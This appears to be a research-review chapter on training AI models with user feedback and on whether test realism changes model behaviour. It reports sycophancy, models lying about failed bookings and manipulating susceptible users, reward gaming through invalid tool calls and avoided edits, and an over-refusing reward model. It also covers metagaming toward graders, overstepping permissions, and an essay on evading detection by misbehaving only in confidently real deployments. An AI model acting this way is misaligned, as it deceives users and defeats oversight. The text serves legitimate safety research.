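A developer can also run two graders and discard the tasks on which they disagree. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, the two judges agreed on 74% of pairs. Excluding ties, they matched the human annotators 83.2% of the time on those pairs, compared with 76.3% overall. Discarding disagreements makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it leaves the requests that are easy to score. The table shows the effect on an invented log.

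| Kind of request | Share of log | Graders agree on | Share after filtering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repair a formula | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Write a note or letter | 30% | 70% | 28% |
| Advise on a decision | 20% | 45% | 12% |

Suppose a model fails on 2% of the formulas, 10% of the notes and 30% of the requests for advice. The same model then has a failure rate of 10% on the full log and 7.6% on the filtered one. Training on the filtered log would shift practice away from advice, where the model most needs to improve.

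Reweighting could restore the share of each kind of request, but not the difficult cases within each kind. The notes that survive would mostly be those with an obviously good or bad answer, and the ones that call for tact would be gone. Filtering by agreement would also keep some tasks on which both graders were wrong for the same reason, since the weak and strong graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' study made the same kinds of mistakes.

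No published study appears to have measured how this filtering affects a trained model. Until one does, it seems safer to drop disputed tasks only from training and keep them in the test set, where people can score them and the developer can report the results separately. Disagreement between graders is also an easy way to choose which answers people should read.

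## Training experiments that use people's reactions as the reward

Maria Keller knows better than any grader whether the note to the owner was what she wanted, and the log may include her reaction. If she replies "too long" or pastes the note into an email unchanged, a developer can turn that reaction into a reward without writing a rubric or running a model judge. But people react rarely and for many reasons, and RL trains a model to get rewarded reactions from people, whatever the reasons behind them.

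### What each reaction may mean

| Reaction | Usual reading | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | Good answer | Keller liked the tone or was saying goodbye |
| Thumbs-down | Bad answer | The assistant gave correct but unwelcome news |
| Follow-up question | Interest | The first answer left something out |
| Same request, rephrased | The first answer failed | She wants a second version to compare |
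| Session abandoned | She gave up | She got what she needed |
| Edit kept | The edit was right | Nobody has checked it yet |
| Edit undone | The edit was wrong | Her plans changed |

Ratings are scarce. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The few people who rate may also differ from the rest. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 5% of the others click thumbs-down. The developer sees 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, even though 80% of users are satisfied. If a new version thanks users so warmly that 3% of the satisfied ones click thumbs-up, the developer sees 24 thumbs-up, although the answers are no better.

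Follow-up messages are far more common, but estimates of how many contain feedback vary. In *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a model labeled 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat as 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a different model and broader categories on the same collection. It classified about 36% of follow-ups as retries of an earlier request with some feedback, which could be as little as an added clarification.

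Some methods score the user's follow-up without using a model to read it. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) subtract a point for words such as "incorrect" and add up to a point for words such as "thanks" or "continue". They shrink the score if the topic changes, because a follow-up on a new topic is weak evidence about the last answer. They tested this only with simulated users, and used the score to choose which remembered preferences to show the model, without retraining it.

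Abandoned sessions are the hardest to use. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) started with about 20,000 WildChat conversations and dropped around 6,000 because the user left after one answer. Their training data therefore includes nothing from those users, whether they were pleased or dissatisfied.

### Grading follow-up messages in WildReward

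Peng and colleagues used English and Chinese follow-up messages from WildChat to train a reward model, a model that predicts how good a response is. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the messages into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, engagement and satisfaction. It labeled a message neutral unless there was strong evidence for another level.

The researchers then used gpt-oss-120b to review the negative labels, because users often complain when an assistant rightly refuses a harmful request. The review corrected 572 labels. The researchers also relabelled 12,310 neutral messages as positive because a similar message within two turns had expressed approval. They checked this second rule on only 20 examples, 18 of which supported it. Dropping the remaining neutral messages left about 186,000 examples.

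Explicit praise is so rare that most of the positive labels must come from engagement, such as a relevant follow-up question. Engagement is a questionable sign of quality. If Keller asks which customer caused the fall in sales, it may be because the note interested her or because it left out the main point.

The four remaining levels have an order but no natural spacing, so the reward model learns the probability that the label $y$ lies above each level. For a conversation and response $x$, its score is

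$$R(x)=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(y>k\mid x)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, between an error correction (2) and engagement (3).

The 572 corrected labels are only 0.3% of the data, but they had a large effect. With the corrections, the smaller of two reward models preferred a refusal of a harmful request in 90.4% of test pairs, compared with 28.5% without them. But its accuracy on ordinary requests, where the helpful answer was the right choice, was 72.0% with the corrections and 97.0% without them. Peng and colleagues say little about this drop. An assistant trained with the corrected reward model might refuse too often.

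The next table compares the larger reward model with the best of eight conventional ones, which learned from pairs of responses ranked by people or models.

| Benchmark | WildReward-8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---:|---:|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

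WildReward did best at choosing a correct answer over a more attractive wrong one, and less well at predicting which answer people prefer. This is surprising for a model trained on people's reactions. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long, wrong answers, which seems plausible. They also found that the same amount of data produced a better reward model when the feedback came from ten times as many users.

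They then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The model wrote several answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst. When the model wrote all its answers before training, its average over six benchmarks rose only from 58.1 to 58.6. When it wrote new answers during training, the average reached 62.6, compared with 60.4 for a conventional reward model used the same way. The second set-up also used eight answers per prompt instead of four, so fresh answers may not explain the whole difference between the set-ups. Researchers call the second set-up "online", but it involved no users. Some of the benchmarks have known answers, and others use model judges.

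### Learning from what the user asked to change

A label such as "error correction" doesn't record what the error was. Jin and colleagues kept that information in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. When a user retries a request with feedback, the model rewrites its earlier answer to take the feedback into account. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one.

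Their second method also works for requests that drew no reaction. A model summarises each user's past conversations as a persona, such as "prefers short answers with figures". The model in training writes 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model ranks them given the persona. The highest- and lowest-ranked answers form the pair.

Both methods then apply DPO with the persona included. For a conversation $x$, persona $p$, preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, training maximises the average of

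$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the pair counts. The bracketed term grows when training raises the preferred answer's probability more than the rejected one's.

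The researchers held out the last five conversations of each of 100 users for evaluation. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original and judged which one the user would rate higher. The table also shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard benchmark of instructions in which GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
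|---|---:|---:|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on what users had said. Rewriting without feedback gained 13.8 points in the first column, and feedback added another 5.7. On AlpacaEval, feedback added half a point. Information from users mattered more for fitting answers to individuals, as one would expect, since a general benchmark doesn't measure how well an answer suits a particular user.

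Filtering mattered more than either. The researchers discarded any rewrite that the existing reward model scored below the original, and applied a further quality filter. Without filtering, the gain on the user-based test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Much of the gain therefore depended on a reward model already trained on other people's preferences.

Ten recruited raters each compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the two trained models to the starting model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. The raters weren't the users who had written the requests. Their comparisons also left out the models trained without feedback or personas, so the results confirm that training helped, but not that users' reactions were the reason.

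Jin and colleagues had no real conversations about mathematics, so they simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in a wrong solution. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. These simulated users were probably more reliable than real ones, because their comments drew on a dataset in which people had already marked the wrong steps.

Kleine Buening and colleagues manage without a reward model or a rewrite. They show the model the user's next message, then measure how that changes the probability of each token (roughly, each word) in the answer it follows. The advantage of token $i$ is

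$$A_i=\log\frac{p_i^{\text{with}}}{p_i^{\text{without}}}$$

where $p_i^{\text{with}}$ is the token's probability when the model can see the follow-up and $p_i^{\text{without}}$ is its probability when the model can't. Suppose the assistant opens with "Great question" and Keller replies "just the number, please". If the model gives "Great" a probability of 0.30 without her reply and 0.03 with it, the advantage is about −2.3, and training makes that opening less likely. An irrelevant follow-up should change the probabilities little, so the model learns little from it.

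The researchers trained models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved by roughly one to three points on each of five benchmark measures. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. No users tried the trained models on these tasks.

### A reaction scores only the response that the person saw

To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama. The users were therefore reacting to different replies from the ones in the data. If a user had asked ChatGPT for more figures, for example, Llama's reply might already have contained plenty, and the complaint would be attached to an answer it didn't fit. Their filter presumably removed some of these cases.

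Anyone who trains a new model on old reactions has a version of this problem. The log records how Keller reacted to one note. The developer wants to know how she would have reacted to whatever the new model writes. In principle, the developer can give each logged reaction the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

so that responses the new model is more likely to give count for more. This can work for a choice among a few actions, but it breaks down for long text. If a note has 200 tokens and the new model typically gives each one 0.9 times its old probability, the weight is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. Nearly every logged reaction then counts for nothing, and a few accidental matches dominate the estimate. Kleine Buening and colleagues couldn't have used such weights anyway, because nobody has published the old models' probabilities for WildChat.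 They say openly that their objective for logged data is biased.

A learned reward model gets around this by predicting how people would react to a response that nobody has seen. This approach assumes that people who stayed silent would have reacted like those who responded. It also assumes that whatever accompanied good reactions in the log will still cause them once RL produces responses unlike any in the log.

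Han and colleagues at Meta tested such predictions on users. They trained a reward model on a million of the assistant's messages, 100,000 of which had received a heart. They then used it to score the answers of ten versions of the assistant to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when Meta tried them on users. This is strong evidence that a reward model can predict reactions to ordinary new responses, but Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly on the model's scores.

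The researchers next trained a version of Llama 3 using the scores and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They gave each of three models at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Live rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The increase in goodbyes comes from the reward model's second assumption. People often use a heart to close a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The end of the conversation probably prompted both the goodbye and the heart, but the reward model learned that goodbyes earn hearts. In one of the paper's examples, a heart-trained model responds to a greeting by saying how nice it was to chat. The most heavily trained model sometimes said goodbye on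 every turn. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Hearts increased mostly in role play, relationship advice and companionship, where the new, more cheerful tone probably suited people. But the original rate was very low, so the 28% gain amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The significance tests also treat every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned models by user and one enthusiastic user may give many hearts. The smaller gain, with a p-value of 0.034, may not be significant in a test that accounts for this. In their introduction, Han and colleagues present the 28% gain alongside maintained helpfulness and safety, but the model with that gain lost 16% of its helpfulness score.

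### Live training at Cursor

Cursor avoids predicting reactions to unseen responses by giving each new model to users and training on what they do. It began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

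$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. To train it, Cursor estimates how a small change to the model would change its average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

where $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is the model's action and $R$ is the reward. The formula requires actions from the model that is being updated, so after each update Cursor has to deploy the new version and collect new reactions. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

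The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). Users benefited from fewer bad interruptions, which is what the reward was designed to encourage.

In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Software in the editor records what users do after each response, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then updates the model, checks it on CursorBench and other tests, and releases it if nothing has become much worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data almost entirely on-policy, meaning that users are reacting to the version of the model being trained. Even so, the reward is noisy, and progress requires large batches.

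Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user a version. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster.

The results are encouraging but hard to evaluate. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or error margins, and don't say how long an edit had to remain in the code to count. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewarded, so they show that it improved those rewarded outcomes with real users, but not whether the code had fewer bugs. Faster responses alone might have reduced complaints. Cursor sells this product and chose which numbers to publish, so the selection probably favors the product.

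The two failures Cursor disclosed are more informative, because the company had less reason to publish them. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail the task, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. If a kept edit earned 1, an undone edit −1 and a question 0, Composer would do better to ask a question whenever an edit had less than a 50% chance of being kept. Tab holds back weak suggestions for the same reason. Tab's users lose little when it shows nothing, but Composer's users have asked for an edit. Cursor noticed the rate of edits falling and changed the reward.

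Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users, because people trying to finish their work notice when the agent fails. They add that a better score means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". That condition is easier to meet in programming, where code can fail a test soon after the user accepts it, than when the reward is praise, which has no similar check.

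### Ratings and the sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that ratings in particular can favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the ratings.

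*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), is more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Both accounts say users' approval played a part, but how much of the change came from the ratings alone is unknown.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI made many candidate versions and A/B tested the best few on some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the eventual winner's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Choosing the release by this test therefore selected for much the same thing as the training had, so the test was poorly suited to catching a model that had become too good at winning approval.

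Some of OpenAI's own testers thought the model felt wrong. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. It also had a commercial reason to do so, because the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure of success for the product team.

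In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That might help if people come to resent flattery. But the sycophantic version had also done well on daily return, and people may return because they depend on the product. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their troubles may cause heavy use as well as result from it, but either way, use is a bad thing to maximise without other checks.

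### Models that learn which users to manipulate

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had warned of a worse problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, another model supplied the ratings, and training made highly rated answers more likely. Before this training, the model had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the scenarios.

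In one scenario, the model tries to book a flight and its tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to say that it had booked the flight, or to talk them out of travelling. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted that encouragement.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. A little arithmetic shows why. Let harmful encouragement raise a susceptible user's rating by $g$ and lower anyone else's by $l$. A model that treats everybody alike gains only if

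$$0.02g>0.98l$$

so $g$ must be more than 49 times $l$. A model that can tell the users apart gains whenever $g$ is above zero. If $g$ is one point on a five-point scale, the average rating rises by just 0.02 points, so nobody would notice the change in an overall score.

The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it then tried more often to talk users out of the trip. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

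These experiments show that RL can find such a strategy if it earns high ratings, but not how often real people would rate it highly, because the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Since then, training on heart reactions at Meta and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at OpenAI has confirmed with real users that rewarding approval can shift a model towards cheerfulness and flattery. Neither company reports that its model singled out susceptible people, but this is weak reassurance because averages could easily hide it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. They don't link these cases to the ratings reward, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that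 the earlier version the company restored was also sycophantic.

OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o update by adding pre-release tests for sycophancy. General tests may not be enough, since those that Williams and colleagues used in 2024 missed harmful behaviour aimed at susceptible users. Replaying logged conversations is more likely to catch it. If 2% of conversations come from susceptible users, a uniform sample of 200,000 contains about 4,000 such conversations, with the cues that would trigger the behaviour. The grader still has to recognise the harm, and in the simulations, model judges usually recognised open encouragement of harmful acts but often missed subtle steering.

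### Training on live use or on logs

The advantage of live training is that the files, tools and users are real, and the reactions are hours old instead of months old. Live training also lets a developer see what people do with the new model's own answers, which can't be found in logs from earlier models.

But this kind of training exposes users to bad responses, because a model learns that a response is bad only after somebody has received it. A bad suggestion from Tab distracts the user for a moment. In Meta's test, at a million prompts per model, the most heavily trained version would have sent about 28,000 replies containing "bye", compared with 7,200 from the baseline. The people who talked to the sycophantic GPT-4o about their mental health had much more at stake, and few would have known that their ratings might shape its behaviour, even if their settings allowed it.

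Each request also happens only once. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but Keller won't read eight versions of a note and react to each independently. A live system gets one reaction and has to compare it with other people's reactions to other requests. An answer can then score higher because the request was easy and the user was cheerful, which is one reason for the large batches. And if Cursor changes Composer's reward, it can rescore old interactions but can't find out how those users would have reacted to a model trained on the new reward.

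A log can't supply those missing reactions either, but researchers can reuse it. They can train two models on the same conversations with one filter changed, and measure the difference, as Peng and colleagues did with their 572 corrections. They can also read the data before training on it, whereas a developer on a five-hour cycle has time for little more than automatic checks.

Fast training cycles also favour reactions that arrive quickly. If Composer writes a faulty formula and Keller's colleague finds it at the end of the quarter, the model has already been rewarded for it and updated hundreds of times. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor's users currently react within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge finished results.

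A developer can also use reactions to decide what a model should practise and base the reward on something else. In the AI Engineer talk *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor describes sorting users' ratings and comments by the weakness they reveal and using the results to guide new tests and harder training problems. For some of these problems, Cursor deletes a feature from a working program and rewards the model when all the tests pass again, so flattering the user doesn't raise the reward. The choice of problems still reflects the minority of users who complain, and many of Keller's requests, such as a tactful note to the owner, can't be checked with tests.

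## Whether more realistic tasks change what models do

Developers who keep users' typos, rebuild old workspaces and hide signs of redaction expect that a model would behave differently if the task were less realistic. Telling a model outright that it is in a test does change its behaviour, but it is much less clear whether models respond to the smaller differences between a good replay and a mediocre one.

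### Telling a model that it is being tested

*Value Leakage* (2026) measures how much models' own values bias their answers. When the researchers began each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, the bias fell sharply in almost every model, and the models mentioned being tested more often. Without the note, most showed little sign of suspecting a test. The note may have worked partly as a request to be careful.

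The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a more direct experiment, in which researchers edited a model's chain of thought. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed remarks about being evaluated and less common when they added such remarks. The effect was clear but partial, possibly because deleting the visible remarks did not remove all of the suspicion.

### Making the test more realistic

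Kissane and colleagues made their coding audits much harder to tell from real sessions, but Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly. When they repeated the experiment with Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for cheating, the rate rose slightly, but the error bars were wide.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With 50 audits per version and a cheating rate near one half, only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more would be statistically significant. The judge still picked out about two-thirds of the more realistic audits, so Sonnet 4.5 may also have been able to recognise both versions. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure whether it is in a test.

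A model can behave differently in a replay even when the replay passes as real. GPT-5.2, for example, had a lower harassment rate in replayed conversations than in the original ones. Differences in the replay software are a more likely explanation than the model suspecting a test.

### When a realistic audit is also a different test

Ahlqvist and colleagues had judge models score "concerning" behaviour, a summary of several kinds of misalignment, in audits with and without critique refinement. With refinement, the score rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. Refinement also made the audits longer, more gradual and less blatant for every model, so the changes in score cannot be attributed to suspicion alone.

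Much of GPT-5.5's score in ordinary audits came from drastic, unrequested actions, such as emailing a regulator. It took these actions when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down, and had no one to turn to. The refined audits never created this situation, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. It had also been the model most willing to carry out blunt harmful requests, and refinement removed those requests.

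Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when the harm was explicit in an ordinary audit, but it complied more often when the harm was part of routine work for a plausible employer. Opus 4.8 had more opportunity to report actions it hadn't performed, because the audits were longer. It also skipped approval steps that only the more realistic system prompts included.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model emails a regulator in 40% of audits where it can't reach a manager and in 5% of those where it can. If the manager is unreachable in 80% of the less realistic audits but only 10% of the more realistic ones, the overall rate falls from 33% to 8.5%, even though the model behaves the same way in each situation and suspicion of being tested plays no part.

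Xiong and colleagues' rewritten role-play prompts had a similar problem, as did Gram, an auditing system for Google's Gemini agents that Ahlqvist and colleagues cite. In Gram, more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero, but the two changes were made together, so the result can't show how much of the reduction was due to realism. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) varied the auditor's resources, from nothing to past transcripts or a real codebase, and concluded that the behaviour an audit draws out can depend on them.

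### Different situations at the same level of realism

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* reports how models behaved when the situation changed but realism stayed almost constant. The researchers cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue each one into three scenarios to test three models. Average realism differed by less than two percentage points between scenarios. The table shows how often each model overstepped.

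| Scenario | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3 |
|---|---:|
| The model's login fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file | 1–6% |
| The user only asks questions, but the model could edit files | 6–31% |
| The task requires changing a locked file | 87–94% |
| The same locked file, with a written rule against unlocking it | 0–13% |

The written rule stopped two of the models completely, while Kimi K3 still broke it in 13 of 100 sessions. A replay that leaves out a project's instruction file could therefore produce a badly wrong rate, even if the task is otherwise convincing.

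The middle range is less certain than the others. A person checked ten of the judge's decisions about question-only sessions and disagreed with three, because in those cases the model had edited only comments or documents.

The researchers also ran the scenarios in Petri without starting from a real session. Judges found those audits less realistic, but the researchers compared only realism, not how often the models overstepped. Comparing the rates of overstepping would have come closer to isolating the effect of starting from a real session, provided the auditor had created the same opportunities to overstep both times.

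### Thinking about the grader during training

RL may make a model think more about tests, however realistic its tasks are. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined OpenAI's o3 during part of its capabilities training, before any safety training. Metagaming is reasoning about graders and oversight, such as guessing that hidden tests will run on submitted code. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

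On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which o3 said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. On difficult engineering tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also grew in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. When asked afterwards to distinguish real transcripts from tests, o3 was not significantly better than before, so it had apparently become more inclined to think about tests without getting better at recognising them.

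The incentives in a scenario also affected how much o3 reasoned about the evaluation. In one test, the researchers told o3 that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and this reasoning increased over training. It did not increase when they reversed the rule so that low scores blocked deployment.

Later training, which included alignment training, had inconsistent effects. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the deployment-threshold test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large fall in the first test comes from better motives or from reasoning that the model no longer writes down.

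A training task made from real use still has a grader. If a developer turns Maria Keller's request about her broken formula into an RL task, the wording is genuine, but a program that recalculates the sheet assigns the reward. An attempt based on a correct guess about the program's checks may score higher, however realistic the wording is. Nobody appears to have tested whether tasks built from production data produce less metagaming than invented ones.

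Schoen and Nitishinskaya also see a risk in turning misbehaviour caught in deployment into new tests and then improving the model's scores on them. Suppose monitoring catches eight of ten kinds of misbehaviour. A model that stops only those eight will score as well on the resulting tests as one that stops all ten. OpenAI has become much more cautious about overfitting to tests made from production data, though it still considers them worth running.

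Confirmed metagaming was rare in live use. It appeared in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal Codex traffic and 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates come from different models and aren't comparable.

### Training on real tasks or invented ones

No public experiment has trained one model on production-derived tasks and a matched model on synthetic tasks, then compared them in deployment. Jackson and colleagues report live results for Composer after training on real use, but they report no comparison with a version that received the same amount of extra training on synthetic tasks. Several studies test part of the question.

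*PersonaForge* (2026) comes closest in design. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to imitate conversations in which the user's messages came from real logs, and another on the same amount of data from simulated users who could react to the assistant. On their own benchmark, the first copy scored 75.6%, the second 80.3% and the original model 76.2%.

The result is evidence against fixed scripts more than against real data, because a logged user can't react to a new reply. The simulated users were also partly based on production data, since the researchers built them from real opening requests, including some from WildChat. The benchmark also favours training with simulated users, because its own simulated users reveal what they want gradually, like those in the training data.

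Training on real data worked better than training on synthetic data in *ProAgentBench* (2026), which tests whether a model can offer help without being asked. A Llama model reached 74.0% accuracy after training on 741 real examples and 62.1% after training on the same number of synthetic ones. The researchers collected the real examples themselves. If the test examples came from the same collection, some of the advantage may come from the similarity between the training and test data.

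*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) trained two copies of a model for customer-service tasks. One learned from conversations with ordinary, cooperative simulated users. The other also learned from simulated users whose behaviour was fitted to real conversations. In 239 chats with 36 recruited people, the second copy completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the first, and took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6%.

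These differences are promising but uncertain. If the chats were split about evenly and were independent of one another, the standard error of the difference in task success would be about 6 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference itself. The participants also worked from supplied scenarios with suggestions on the screen, so their chats weren't ordinary use.

Two RL studies suggest that the match between training and use matters more than whether a task is real. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025) used real software problems in a full build system and in a simplified one. Imitation training improved a model in the full system, and RL improved a model in the simplified one, but neither model's gains carried over to the other system. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that RL on synthetic agent tasks alone substantially improved performance on other benchmarks,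 while RL on only coding and search tasks did not improve performance on those benchmarks. Synthetic tasks can therefore teach skills that transfer, at least to other benchmarks.

A company with Cursor's traffic could run the missing experiment. It would train two copies of one model, one on more realistic tasks than the other, with equal numbers of tasks and equally strict graders, then randomly assign each user to one of the copies. If 10% of users normally sent a dissatisfied follow-up, the company would need about 155,000 users per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9.7%.

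### Can a model that misses a few tests still avoid detection?

*Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness*, a forum essay from 2026, argues that evaluation awareness is less dangerous than it seems. On this view, developers don't need every test to be convincing, because even a few convincing tests could expose a misbehaving model. To illustrate the reasoning, suppose a model misbehaves unless it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. In 1,000 tests it will miss about 10, and developers could catch it in any of those. If the misses are independent, the chance that it recognises all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

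The calculation assumes that every missed test offers an opportunity to misbehave and that the grader always notices misbehavior. If only one missed test in ten offers an opportunity and the grader catches half the cases, the chance of catching the model at least once falls to about 39%.

The missed tests may also all be low-stakes. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 tests are ordinary requests like Keller's and 100 offer a chance to disable a safety monitor. A model could recognise all 100 high-stakes tests, miss 10 of the ordinary ones and still have a 99% recognition rate. If it misbehaves only when the stakes are high, its behaviour on the 10 missed tests would not show that. This is plausible because Souly and colleagues found high-stakes scenarios the hardest to disguise. A developer should therefore measure recognition separately for high-stakes tests.

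A more careful model could behave well by default and misbehave only when it is confident that the situation is real. The essay points out that this strategy doesn't require the model to recognise any tests, and that it could work even if the model were confident of this in just 1% of high-stakes situations after release. When the essay's author asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models how they would act if they were misaligned, the models said without prompting that they would need to be careful about tests they didn't recognise.

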